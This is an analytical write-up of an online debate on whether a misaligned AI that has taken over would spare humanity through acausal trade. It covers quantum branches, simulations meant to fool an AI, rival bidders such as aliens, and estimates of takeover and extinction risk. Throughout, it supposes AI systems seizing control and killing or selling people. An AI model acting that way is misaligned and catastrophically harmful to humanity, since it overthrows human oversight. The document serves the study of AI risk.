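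Another commenter defended safety work by comparing it to voting, which can make sense as part of what many similar people do even if no single vote matters. Matolcsi had already seen that this raises a problem for Soares. If Soares's choices are linked to those of people in worlds that could go either way, it is hard to see why he denies that humans could make an insurance contract with those same people.

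### What Soares conceded

When Matolcsi pressed the point, Soares agreed that in some plausible worlds the success rate from today is well above 2^−75. Soares's best guess was still that if the Earth is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75 flips, though Soares hadn't thought about it in detail and might be missing a clever way to use them. Starting fifty years ago, 75 flips would very likely be enough.

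Soares abandoned a separate argument that began with dath ilan, a fictional Earth from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories that is much better at coordinating than ours. Suppose that one branch in a billion is like dath ilan and survives, and the rest are like Earth and die. The survivors could use about 30 quantum coin flips to pick one of the billion dead civilisations and spend a millionth of their resources on it. That works out to about a quadrillionth of a universe for each dead civilisation on average, although Soares wrote a quintillionth. Either amount would be enough to run stored minds, but not to compensate for a year's delay.

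Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know which civilisations had really existed. They could easily imagine plausible ones, just as anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of gas molecules in a box. It is far harder to describe only the arrangements that could have come from gas squeezed into one corner long ago. If 50 bits of uncertainty remained, the survivors would have 2^50 candidates for each real civilisation, and almost all their resources would go to civilisations that never existed. Soares thought 1,000 bits might easily remain.

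Matolcsi offered Soares a $100 bet on the question and proposed that a panel of judges decide it. While they were drafting the terms in private, Matolcsi changed Soares's mind by arguing that the survivors don't need to pick out the right civilisation if an AI can't tell whether it is in the real world or in one of their simulations. They could also wait for an alien species in their own part of space to build a misaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI. Soares called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and granted that a meaningful share of aliens might give humans resources because of an agreement and not merely on a whim.

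Soares still thought that humans who survive in other branches would have little to offer if we die, because failure in one branch is correlated with failure in others. He thought any rescue was more likely to come from aliens, for reasons of their own.

### Widening the class

Matolcsi thought the relevant branches could just as well start 200 years ago as today. On this view, the argument only requires a civilisation similar enough to ours that a plan to compensate AIs here is evidence of a similar plan there. People would naturally make such plans if they didn't know in advance whether alignment would succeed.

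The groups whose success rate might count range from people who share all our memories to every species that ever evolved. Soares thinks that widening the group only exchanges one problem for another, because if we are dead, so are almost all the people most like us, while distant species have an enormous number of other lost civilisations to care about.

Matolcsi replied that the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, not the number of lost ones. This is right about whether winners have enough resources to help the losers. If 1 per cent of civilisations succeed, each winner has 99 losers to support, whether there are a hundred civilisations or a hundred trillion. A wider class of civilisations may well have a better ratio than a narrow one, because it includes species more competent than us, but its members have less reason to favour humans.

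To compare those two effects, suppose that one in 10 million branches of recent human history succeeds and that the winners spend 1 per cent of their resources on lost humans. Each lost world would then get a billionth of a universe. It would get ten times as much in Greenblatt's earlier example, in which 1 per cent of evolved life succeeds and spends a millionth of its resources on rescues. These strangers are 10,000 times less generous than the human winners, but there are 100,000 times as many of them for each loser. Even so, their offer only just meets Matolcsi's minimum.

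The estimates in the thread cover a huge range, and some of them are only lower limits.

| Who counts | Success rate | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, as they would judge it, if they are going to lose | Far below 2^−75 | Soares |
| Branches that split from ours about 35 years ago | At least one in 10 billion | Greenblatt |
| All human branches of the last 12,000 years, if ours fails | Well under 1 per cent | Soares |
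| Civilisations that look about as competent as ours | About 65 per cent on average | Greenblatt |
| All evolved life | 1 per cent as a cautious figure, 50 per cent as a naive guess | Greenblatt |

Greenblatt expected people in branches that split 35 years ago to care about ours. Many people over 50 would exist in both, and they would want to save other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt thought they would value us at least a tenth as much as they would if the branches had never diverged. Matolcsi wondered what was so special about recent branches. If the success rate had been one in a million 40 years ago, people over 40 could be the ones to promise compensation.

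Soares was much more doubtful that rescuers would come from human history. To find a population able to solve alignment, one would probably have to go back at least a generation and hope that changes in the weather caused unusually capable people to be born. Such populations would be a very small fraction of the total. Soares was willing to assume that 1 per cent of evolved life succeeds, but doubted that those successful species would spend a millionth of their wealth on saving species in general. They might prefer to help their own relatives.

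Who the rescuers are also affects whether humans can claim any part in their own rescue. Matolcsi argued that our willingness to pay is evidence that others would pay too, so our decision helps to save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building, says "I would do that if I were big and strong", and takes some of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a distant civilisation like dath ilan, but thought the link between the decisions would be fairly strong for genetic copies of people now alive.

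### When everyone fails together

A wider class helps only if some of its members succeed when we fail. Suppose each of 100 civilisations has an 85 per cent chance of losing control to AI. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 100 lose control is about one in 11 million. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 85 per cent, even though the average success rate is 15 per cent in both cases.

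The difficulty of alignment is an obvious reason for civilizations to succeed or fail together, since the relevant facts of computer science are the same everywhere. But civilizations also differ in competence, which makes their outcomes less correlated. A problem too hard for us might be manageable for a species that was more patient or better at coordinating.

Greenblatt understood Soares to put the chance of takeover at about 85 per cent. To find out how much correlation Soares believed in, Greenblatt asked Soares to consider all the civilisations that Soares would today judge as competent as ours. Greenblatt argued that even in the worst tenth of cases, where the facts about alignment are very unfavourable, surely more than 0.1 per cent of those civilisations would keep control. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the winners could save everyone with about one part in 100,000 of their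 resources, by Matolcsi's figure for the resources needed.

Greenblatt was more hopeful, estimating a 35 per cent chance of takeover in our world and that, in the worst tenth of cases, 30 per cent of similar civilisations would still avoid it. The winners would then need to spend only 2.3 parts in 100 million. Greenblatt added that these figures didn't come from very careful thought, and that the argument assumes no large correlation between a universe's measure and its chance of takeover.

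Soares rejected the floor of 0.1 per cent because the failures might be "hypercorrelated". In many of the worlds where he expects us to die, dath ilan could solve alignment but Earth couldn't come close. Other civilisations that look as doomed as ours would then fail too, so joining with them would be little better than joining with other branches of human history.

The disagreement is about how steeply success depends on competence. Greenblatt's floor is safe if a civilisation slightly better than ours has a fair chance, but it could be far too high if success requires competence close to dath ilan's and all of Greenblatt's look-alikes fall far short of that. Nobody in the thread had a way to measure this. The wider class could still include rescuers as competent as dath ilan, but they would have to care about civilisations that did much worse than they did.

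Matolcsi suggested two ways to make an AI that had taken over less sure that humans had failed everywhere else. Humans who had succeeded could simulate civilisations even less coordinated than our own. An AI that took over one of these might infer that more competent humans existed elsewhere and were running the simulation. They could also tamper with a simulated AI's calculations so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI that calculated a very low chance would then have reason to distrust its result, although Matolcsi wasn't sure that it was ethical to interfere with an AI's mind.

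Greenblatt thought that these tricks would matter only for AIs with a poor decision theory. Matolcsi compared the first trick to a promise by competent civilisations to rescue less competent ones. Greenblatt agreed that such a promise could work, but that makes the trick a way of trading for rescues, which leaves the success rate unchanged.

### Estimates from 2025 and later

Greenblatt's September 2025 notes for Redwood Research are sometimes relevant to this debate, but their figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so they don't measure the success rate. Given a takeover, the notes put the expected share of people killed at about 50 per cent and the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. Combined with Greenblatt's 2024 estimate of a 35 per cent chance of takeover, this would make extinction about 9 per cent likely overall.

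The notes put the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 per cent. This figure includes both the AI's own concern for humans and compensation from aliens or other branches, so it isn't an estimate of how often trade would work. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that nearly everyone with resources would rather spend them on something else. But a tiny fraction willing to spend them on keeping humans alive could be enough, and Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some exist, because more competent aliens might succeed at alignment even if it is very hard.

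A commenter under the notes was much less hopeful about help from other humans, and put only 1 per cent on an AI sparing us because of trade with branches where humans solved alignment. The commenter expected those branches to be too sparse to have much to bargain with, but put 5 to 10 per cent on an AI sparing us because of trade with aliens, including aliens it might one day meet. This is roughly Soares's position, with a little more confidence in trade with aliens.

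Another reply to the notes gave a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving under total AI control, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The writer put expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 per cent. That fits if the first two outcomes are the takeovers, which would make the chance of takeover 37 per cent, very close to Greenblatt's estimate.

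All of these are statements of confidence. A person who gives takeover a 35 per cent chance might believe that 65 per cent of branches avoid it, or that either nearly all or nearly none do, without knowing which. The 2025 figures therefore don't determine how much the winners could give.

### Choosing a strategy at random

In May 2025 a LessWrong post proposed that civilisations should deliberately create variety among their branches by having each planet choose its approach to AI at random. If one survivor can rescue many others, ensuring that some branches survive may matter more than giving each branch the best possible chance. Choosing at random would avoid what the post calls "logical risk", the danger that the same mistaken reasoning could lead every civilisation to the same failure.

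In the post's example, people agree in advance on a date to draw a random number. If the number falls in the top 5 per cent, everyone adopts the very pessimistic strategy of Soares's institute and does what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, with less arguing and more urgency. People reluctant to go that far could use the top 1 per cent instead.

In a simple model, there are two strategies, exactly one of which works, and people are 60 per cent confident in the first. If every branch follows it, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all lose. If 5 per cent of branches follow the second strategy instead, the expected success rate drops from 60 to 59 per cent, but at least 5 per cent of branches succeed whichever strategy works. Even in the worse case, the winners could then save everyone with 19 parts in 100 million of their resources. Switching only 0.1 per cent of branches would lower the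 expected success rate by just 0.02 percentage points and guarantee Greenblatt's floor.

If the random number came from a quantum source, the rescuers would share an unusually large part of their history with the people they saved, because their branches would have split only on the day of the draw. A 5 per cent chance corresponds to between four and five coin flips, far fewer than 75. This may be the kind of clever use of quantum luck that Soares admitted not looking for. It works because people have agreed to act on the result, so a few random bits can change what a whole civilisation does.

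The model assumes that at least one of the available strategies works. If none does, as Soares fears for a doomed Earth, choosing among them at random achieves nothing. People would also have to carry out the randomly chosen strategy even if most of them thought it was worse than another. A commenter asked what it would mean for a civilisation to have a strategy, since its members decide for themselves.

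The post accepts that someone who cares only about the total number of happy lives might object to randomising because it lowers the expected number of successes. It argues that a few surviving civilisations could still do a great deal, partly because rescue might take very few resources. By its estimate, sufficiently efficient computers could run the minds of all eight billion people on about 16 kilowatts, so a single surviving civilisation could easily support a thousand copies of humanity. Compensating an AI for sparing a living population would take far more resources.

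## Whether the variety of AI goals shrinks the share

Paperclips are only an example, and misaligned AIs might want almost anything. Soares raised this as an objection to trade between branches. If humanity survives in 1 per cent of its branches, AIs might make paperclips in perhaps another 1 per cent, giant gold obelisks in another 1 per cent, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed everyone else, and they would have many kinds of AI to trade with.

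The commenter quetzal_rainbow quantified the objection. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI a civilisation like ours builds, so that there are 2^100 possibilities. If the winners must simulate every possible AI and offer each ten planets, they need 10^34 planets by the commenter's count, but the observable universe has enough matter for only about 10^30 Earths. If they used all of it on 10^29 simulations, an AI would put its chance of being in one at 1 in 10,000, so it would expect a thousandth of a planet in return for giving up one.

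This calculation contains an error, because 2^100 is about 10^30, not 10^33. With the right figure, the AI would expect about 0.8 of a planet, which is nearly enough. But ten more bits would cut that amount by a factor of about a thousand, so the objection doesn't depend on the error.

### Drawing a goal at random

Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to compensate every possible AI. Each can spin "a big quantum wheel" and compensate only the AI it lands on. The wheel lands on different AIs in different branches, so AIs with every goal are compensated somewhere. According to a footnote in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, this works only if winning civilisations draw each goal about as often as real AIs have it. Matolcsi thinks they could do so by simulating how such AIs come to be built, though he worries that his argument may be wrong.

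The algebra supports him. Suppose that a fraction *f* of lost worlds have an AI with some particular goal, and that winners draw that goal with probability *g* and then spend a fraction *y* of their resources on it. AIs with that goal gain from the deal if

*p* × *g* × *y* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

If winners draw accurately, *g* equals *f* and the two cancel. This leaves the acceptance condition for a multiverse in which every AI wants paperclips, which contains no term for the number of goals.

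For example, if there are 1,000 worlds of equal measure and the success rate is 10 per cent, 100 worlds are won and 900 are lost. One unit is the amount an AI gives up by sparing its humans. Each winner draws one goal and spends nine units on it.

| Goal | Frequency | Lost worlds | Units the AIs give up | Won worlds that draw it | Units the AIs receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 60% | 540 | 540 | 60 | 540 |
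| Gold obelisks | 30% | 270 | 270 | 30 | 270 |
| Staples | 10% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

Every kind of AI breaks even, and each winner gives up the same nine units as it would if all 900 AIs wanted paperclips. Little goes toward each rare goal, but there are also few AIs with that goal to compensate.

Instead of drawing one goal at random, winners could divide their payment among all the goals, since an AI with linear goals values a small certain payment as much as a large unlikely one of equal expected size. One commenter suggested computing an average in this way. If a payment of nine parts in 100 million were split evenly among 2^100 goals, each goal would get roughly five trillion tonnes of matter, about half the mass of Mars's moon Phobos. Drawing one goal would be simpler than building 2^100 different things.

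The wheel argument seems to need a real multiverse, because only one of the possible AI goals would occur in a single world. Greenblatt thought the argument would still work in a single world if the AI is updateless and starts from reasonable beliefs about which worlds are possible. Such an AI would keep to the deal even if the worlds where it benefits turn out not to exist. Matolcsi deferred to him on this.

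avturchin reached the same conclusion by way of resurrection. Someone who tries to bring back a dead person by filling a file with quantum random numbers has almost no chance of producing the right mind. But if people in enough other branches do the same for their own dead, somebody somewhere produces each of the minds that are wanted. In the same way, a wrong model of our AI is a correct model of someone else's. avturchin concluded that only the chance of alignment matters, and that the rest can be ignored as a first approximation.

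### Goals that humans would refuse to serve

Since the condition applies to each goal separately, winners can refuse to fulfil some goals without affecting the deal for the others. Matolcsi expects some goals to raise this issue, because an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings. Some AIs might want things so cruel that giving them ten planets would be an atrocity, though filling space with rats on heroin would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

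Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute with these AIs. If an AI's great joy were hunting foxes, it might get 30 planets instead of ten and hunt robot foxes, which it would find less authentic but still enjoy. If one AI in ten needed three times as many planets, the average number given to each AI would rise by only 20 per cent.

Other AIs may care about the particular humans in their own world, and no number of planets elsewhere would make up for leaving those humans free. Matolcsi accepts that some AIs would be impossible to bargain with and would destroy the Earth, but expects this to be relatively rare. If they made up a tenth of the total, humans would die in a tenth of the lost worlds, and the amount humans would have to offer to survive in the rest would not change.

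### What inaccurate draws cost

The cancellation fails if winners draw a goal less often than real AIs have it. If they draw it 2^*k* times too rarely, an error of *k* bits, they must multiply the payment by 2^*k* to satisfy the AIs that have that goal. The table assumes a success rate of 10 per cent and a survival price of one in 100 million.

| Error in bits | How many times too rarely winners draw the goal | Share of its resources each won world must pay |
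|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accurate | 9 in 100 million |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 9 per cent |
| 23 | About 8 million | 75 per cent |
| 24 | About 17 million | 151 per cent |

Humans therefore run out of resources at about 23 bits. The limit falls to about 20 bits if the success rate is 1 per cent, and to between six and seven bits if it is one in a million. Using Ord's estimate of the loss from a year's delay raises the limit to 29 bits.

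An error of this size could easily arise. Suppose real AIs had 2^70 different goals in equal numbers, and winners who knew nothing about those goals drew evenly from 2^100 possible goals. The winners would draw each real goal 2^30 times too rarely, and each winner would then need about 97 universes.

Smaller errors might do no harm. Suppose that winners in the example above draw paperclips 50 per cent of the time, obelisks 30 per cent and staples 20 per cent. The paperclip AIs as a group would receive 450 units for the 540 they give up, and the staple AIs would receive 180 for 90. A paperclip AI that knew this would refuse, and the humans in 540 worlds would die unless winners raised the payment from 9 units to 10.8. But an AI that couldn't tell whether winners were drawing its goal too often or too rarely would have no reason to refuse. The ratio of the actual rate to the correct one, averaged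 over all 900 AIs, is one, because the winners' probabilities add up to 100 per cent and drawing one goal too rarely means drawing others too often.

That average drops below one only if winners direct part of what they give toward goals that no real AI has. Soares thought they would direct nearly all of it that way.

### Gas in a box

Soares's comparison with gas once squeezed into the corner of a box is about entropy. Entropy here means the number of bits needed to pick out one possibility from those that fit what is known. The laws of motion never turn two different starting arrangements into the same one, so the gas has no more possible arrangements now than it had in the corner, but they no longer lie close together.

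Soares pictures these arrangements as thin, wiggly curves all over a disk. It is easy to pick a point on the disk, but hardly any points lie on a curve. If the corner was an eighth of the box, each molecule adds three bits of uncertainty, for a total of nearly 2 × 10^24 bits in a mole of gas.

In this comparison, the disk is the set of histories that look plausible, and the curves are the histories that quantum physics produces with appreciable measure. If the winners invented a plausible Earth with a plausible AI, its history would almost always fall between the curves. Starting the simulation a little earlier wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help to guess how the gas was arranged ten minutes ago and run it forward. Soares thought they would have to start from the Big Bang.

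Soares's guess of 50 or more leftover bits already assumed that a distant branch of humanity would use whole stars' worth of resources to narrow down the possible AI goals. He called it very generous to suppose that a ten-millionth of a universe could narrow them that far. If one branch in a billion survives and 50 bits remain, the survivors could give each lost civilisation about a thirtieth of a star by using everything they had. Even at a success rate of 10 per cent, each successful branch would need about 100 million universes to secure a year's delay. At 50 bits, these branches could still have stored minds run at 10^−25 of a universe, which would take about a billionth of each world they won. They could secure nothing at 1,000 bits, which Soares thought quite possible.

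These figures count errors about histories, but what an AI receives depends on its goal. A person who can't say where a single molecule is can still predict the pressure of the gas very well. Likewise, winners could get every detail of our history wrong and still draw paperclips 60 per cent of the time, if imagined histories led to paperclip maximisers as often as real ones do. How much the entropy matters depends on whether an AI's goal, like the pressure, can be predicted without knowing the details. Even if small accidents of training decide the goal, the draw is still accurate as long as every goal is about as likely in imagined histories as in real ones. The draw becomes inaccurate if imagined histories lead to systematically different goals.

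### Whether the AI can tell

Matolcsi's main answer was that the AI is in the same position as the winners. He described a universe with only two AIs, a paperclip maximiser and a corkscrew maximiser. One is in the real world and the other is in a simulation run by aliens in a distant galaxy. God tells both AIs this, but not which is which. The simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives one up, while the real AI will just lose the planet. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. The aliens therefore don't need to know what the real AI wants, or anything about its history, as long as it can't rule out being the simulated one.

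Soares replied that the argument depends on what God tells them. Without that message, an AI would compare the chance that it is in a real branch with the chance that it is in one simulation out of the 2^*N* that the aliens might have run, where *N* is the entropy of their guesses. The second chance is about 2^*N* times smaller, so the AI can be almost certain that it is real unless the aliens run an exponential number of simulations.

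Matolcsi thought this counted the uncertainty on only one side. Suppose half of all civilisations align their AI and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. For every two civilisations there is one real takeover and two simulated ones, so a young AI that knows only this should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts might be very unlikely in real histories. If the AI can't tell which, it must consider each fact equally likely whether or not it is in a simulation, so the chance remains two thirds.

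The argument depends on whether the AI or the winners have the better model of physics. If the AI could work out which histories quantum physics really produces, and the winners could not, it would recognise its own history as real. Matolcsi granted that this would ruin the scheme, but saw no reason why a young AI should know more physics than a civilisation with superintelligent help and the resources of whole galaxies.

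The commenter dxu defended Soares with an argument from simplicity. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of reasoning that considers every computer program capable of producing one's observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program that puts the AI in a real history has to describe the laws of physics and then locate the AI. A program that puts it in a simulation has to describe the same laws, locate a civilisation that runs simulations, and then locate the right simulation inside it. The simulation program is longer, so it gets less weight.

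Matolcsi answered that both programs must specify a branch, a planet, a time and a place, whether the place is the Earth or a server somewhere else. If computers were the problem, winners could let biological life evolve on a distant planet and watch it build an AI. Soares said that this would be right if the winners could run only one simulation. With 2^*N* to choose from, the program needs *N* more bits to specify which one. Matolcsi no longer expected either of them to persuade the other, and offered the bet.

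### A sale to local aliens

Soares dropped the entropy argument while they were settling the terms. One reason he gave in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was that simulations run on real machines in real branches, so they have their own measure however uncertain the people running them are. Waiting for a nearby species to build its own AI would also avoid the guessing, because physical events would already have determined which AI was built.

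Soares also accepted that AIs should take the winners' offers even when the winners' guesses have very high entropy, provided the simulations are convincing and AIs can't predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. Under those conditions, AIs that accept control more of the multiverse on average. Like the earlier point about pressure, this requires the winners to get the goals right but not the histories.

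dxu still disagreed. Winners would never run most of the simulations they might have run, so an AI with a real history would almost certainly have no simulated twin. An ideal reasoner that knew this would conclude that it was real. dxu acknowledged that this assumes an ability to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited reasoner has, and invited correction. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence in this way, and that the simulators' buying power would fall dramatically if they couldn't.

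dxu is probably right about an ideal reasoner, but the AI in Matolcsi's scheme has to decide while it is still young. The objection is also much more damaging to schemes that rely on fooling the AI than to plain acausal trade, which an AI might accept even if it knew it was real.

Soares thought the question hardly mattered by then, because he saw a simpler arrangement behind the scheme. Suppose that winners hide from a nearby AI, wait to see whether it gives its makers one star, and pay it two stars if it does. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star, and give the makers a second star to live on. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers get one. Soares calls the direct purchase "sale to local aliens". An AI that expected to meet such buyers would have a reason to keep its makers, or at least a copy of them.

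A sale in person also removes the problem of variety, because the buyer can ask the AI what it wants. But it works only if a willing buyer is within reach. Soares also expected the results to be weird rather than nice, since aliens may have their own reasons for buying humans. Matolcsi still wanted winners to run some simulations, which would give an AI some reason to spare its humans even if it later found no friendly aliens in its part of the universe. He didn't think the remaining disagreement was very important.

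### The cost of finding partners

A trade can also fail because finding a partner takes more resources than the trade would gain. The commenter JamesFaville gave this as one reason a distant AI might turn down a deal with humans. The problem is most serious if every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark suggests, because our world might then look no more attractive to a trader than uncountably many others. If nearly all the resources belonged to a countable number of civilisations with ordinary computers, the chance that any of them would examine our world would be infinitesimal.

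Critics of multiverse-wide trade on LessWrong have argued that even whole galaxies of computers would be far too little to search for trading partners. Finding one partner wouldn't be enough either, since the value of a policy depends on its average effect over all the agents who might respond to it. Defenders of the trade reply that traders can narrow the search to worlds with physics like their own and to agents whose goals are easy to satisfy. For instance, an AI that would ideally like one very precise molecular shape might accept a large number of granite spheres instead.

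JamesFaville thought the resources required might plausibly deter aliens, but didn't expect them to deter AIs built on Earth. These AIs would already know a lot about humans, and the humans who won would know roughly how such AIs come about. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the payment of nine parts in 100 million is worth more than three quadrillion stars. Winners could use another 100 billion stars, about a galaxy's worth, to work out which AI to pay, which would add only one part in 34,000 to the total.

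That estimate assumes that a good imitation of human history is enough to sample AI goals at the right frequencies. If winners had to simulate much of the quantum multiverse from the Big Bang onward, as Soares feared, the search would take far more resources than they have. Soares also questioned whether a distant civilisation that identified a lost one would trade with the lost civilisation's AI at all. Working out exactly whom to save might be no harder than working out what that AI wants, and simulating the victims directly would avoid the transaction costs of dealing with it.

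## Who else would bargain over what the AI controls

A misaligned AI that could trade with distant humans could also trade with anyone else able to predict it. Some of those parties might want the Earth, its people, or the resources the AI would give up by sparing them, and humans would have to outbid these rivals. Others might want humans to survive, or share some human goals, and could add to what humans can offer. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares named competing offers as one of three basic obstacles to Matolcsi's proposal.

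### When a rival AI can outbid humans

Soares gives the example of a staple-maximising AI in another lost branch. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser that killed us turns its last planet into staples. The staple maximiser's branch may also have more measure than the branch where humans are bidding, so its paperclips would count for more.

An AI with linear goals would have no reason to make this offer. Suppose the staple AI's world has measure *s* and the paperclip AI's world has measure *t*. The staple AI makes paperclips on *a* of its planets in exchange for staples on *b* of the paperclip AI's planets. The staple AI gains staples only if *t* × *b* is greater than *s* × *a*, and the paperclip AI gains paperclips only if *s* × *a* is greater than *t* × *b*, so they can't both gain. If the staple AI's world had more measure, its paperclips would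 be worth more to the paperclip AI, but the staples it gives up would be worth more by the same factor.

A commenter made a similar point using Thneeds, the garments that everyone supposedly needs in Dr Seuss's *The Lorax*. If one person gives another a Thneed, one loses exactly what the other gains, and transaction costs leave them worse off overall. The commenter thought that asking an AI for the solar system was this kind of trade, because everybody wants to use the matter. A more promising request would be for an AI to stop torturing simulated humans, if it could remove the suffering and still learn nearly everything it wanted from the simulations. Matolcsi answered that the Earth is also a good thing to trade for, because he wants to keep it much more than most AIs want to use it up.

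A rival AI could still outbid humans if it had some further advantage. For example, its planets might suit paperclips so well that it could make three for every staple it gave up, and then both AIs would gain from trading two paperclips for each staple. It might also weight worlds differently from the paperclip AI, and so care more about staples in our branch than about staples in its own.

Humans could compete even against rivals with fairly large advantages of this sort. If rivals would buy everything the AI has at *k* times its value to the AI, humans would have to pay *k* times the survival price. At a success rate of 10 per cent and Matolcsi's price for a year's delay, a *k* of 1,000 would raise the payment from 9 parts in 100 million to 9 parts in 100,000. Humans would run out of resources only when *k* reached about 11 million.

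AIs with different goals could also make objects that serve both, such as a combined paperclip and corkscrew. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) explains why linear traders gain little from this. If two parties each control a galaxy, and each gets nearly everything it could want from both, trade has only doubled what each has. A hundredfold gain would require an object close to ideal for 100 different goals. Doubling the value of the AI's resources would double what humans had to give up, to 18 parts in 100 million. Matolcsi, who had suggested the combined paperclip and corkscrew, didn't think such objects affected the deal over the Earth.

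Rivals with a special interest in the Earth would be more dangerous, but Matolcsi expects few of them. When a commenter asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't run its own simulations, rewarding young AIs that rewrote themselves to want paperclips, Matolcsi replied that many people would give up a whole galaxy in a won world to keep the Earth in a lost one. An AI elsewhere has nothing on Earth that it already wants to protect, and if its goals are linear, it would never trade several planets for one.

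This seems right about the Earth itself, though it leaves out AIs whose goals can be fully satisfied. Soares pointed out that the value of the humans' offer depends on how the AI's goals saturate and on who else is bidding. An AI that wants only to finish some limited task might already have enough offers to be sure of finishing it. Humans could then add nothing, so the AI would have no reason to spare them, even though it would lose very little by doing so.

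Matolcsi also considers whether an AI might think of too many potential simulators with too many different wishes. It might then ignore them all, or obey whichever seemed most likely to exist, whether or not it was friendly. Matolcsi doubts that many candidates are as likely as a successful humanity, which has an obvious reason to simulate the Earth at this point in its history. But Soares expected most competing offers to come from parties that weren't simulating anything, and Matolcsi's answer doesn't rule those out.

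### Crocodiles and crows

Civilisations that arose earlier, or more often, might have far more to bargain with than humans. The commenter who wrote about Thneeds imagined the Earth's possible futures from the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago. In perhaps 20 per cent of them, descendants of the crocodiles' ancient relatives build an aligned AI. Humans evolve in perhaps 5 per cent, and keep control of their AI in only 0.01 per cent. On these invented figures, crocodile civilisations have 2,000 times the measure of human ones. An AI might therefore commit to finding out what the dominant coalition wants and ignore the humans.

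The commenter acknowledged that an AI built by humans could predict humans more easily, since it would have some to study. But once an AI had worked out how to bargain with hypothetical humans, bargaining with hypothetical crows or whales might not be much harder.

Using crows as an example, Matolcsi answered that such civilisations wouldn't care enough. People don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, although baboons are much closer relatives. Matolcsi doesn't expect future humans to simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilisation in order to reward the crows that treat baboons well. No crow of 50 million years ago wished for a commitment to give such rewards, but some of the humans who control the future may have lived through the 2020s and may remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families.

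The crocodiles have 2,000 times the measure, and so 2,000 times as much to bargain with, but that doesn't give them a reason to use it on our Earth. If they did care about their relatives here, they would probably ask the AI to leave some wetlands alone, and humans could survive alongside those. Humans win 0.2 per cent of the worlds where they evolve, so at Matolcsi's rate they could still save the rest by offering about 5 parts in a million of their resources.

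### Aliens who would buy humans

The rivals Soares takes most seriously are local aliens who might buy humans, or stored copies of their minds, for their own purposes. He expects such sales to account for more of what people might experience after a takeover than deals with distant humans would. If distant parties did win the bidding, his top guess is that they would be a coalition of kind aliens rather than surviving branches of humanity.

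Soares reasons about the buyers' motives from what people say they would do themselves. People who say they would rescue aliens from a misaligned AI, and teach them about friendship, don't usually limit this to aliens who would have done the same for us. Their generosity therefore seems to come from kindness rather than an agreement. If alien buyers also act on their own wishes, what happens to humans depends on those wishes. Some aliens might give humans a pleasant life, while others might reshape them into the kind of creature those aliens prefer.

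Greenblatt granted that some aliens might spend a huge fraction of their resources on performing rituals with the original civilisation, which would let them outbid everyone, but he doubted that such aliens existed. He also pointed out that stored minds are a non-rival good, meaning that more than one buyer can have them, because an AI can copy them freely, so a kind buyer and a sinister one could both get what they traded for.

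Because the AI can sell copies of the same mind to several buyers, it is easier for humans to get some good outcome but harder for them to avoid a bad one. A friendly buyer who wants to give people a second life needs only a copy of each mind and doesn't have to outbid anybody. A buyer who wants to prevent the AI from selling other copies has to compensate it for every lost sale. Greenblatt acknowledged that people might object to someone using their minds in alien rituals. The problem doesn't arise in the same way for people living on the original Earth, because only one buyer can decide what happens to them.

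### What evolved species could spend on rescue

Evolved species that kept control of their AI might give up resources to save others. Greenblatt's general version of the acceptance condition includes all the resources anyone spends on sparing existing civilisations, so alien contributions add to human ones.

Greenblatt gave estimates of 50 and 1 per cent for the share of resources that evolved life controls, and also considered 0.1 per cent. The table assumes that evolved life spends a millionth of its resources on rescue in all three cases, although Greenblatt gave that figure only for the 1 per cent case. It also assumes that misaligned AIs control everything else and that the rescuers divide their spending evenly among the lost worlds.

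| Share controlled by evolved life | Rescue spending as a share of all resources | Amount for each lost world | Compared with Matolcsi's price for a year's delay | Compared with Ord's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million | 100 times as much | 5,000 times as much |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100 million | About equal | About 50 times as much |
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion | A tenth | About 5 times as much |

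Some estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humans are lower still. In a comment under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Even the rescuers in the bottom row of the table could offer enough to cover that loss. But none of the rescuers in the table could offer nearly enough to compensate an AI for a less violent takeover. If sparing people lowered the AI's chance of winning by 1 per cent, the rescuers in the top row would have only a ten-thousandth of what they needed.

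The estimate of how much evolved life controls therefore matters less than whether anyone would give a millionth of it to strangers, and Soares doubted that anyone would. He saw no reason in decision theory for successful species to help "particularly foolish and doomed aliens". They would also have better uses for resources set aside against disaster. For example, a competent civilisation might contain a few rogues with a small chance of launching an AI before it was ready. To protect its own people, the civilisation could work out precisely what that AI would want and offer it a deal.

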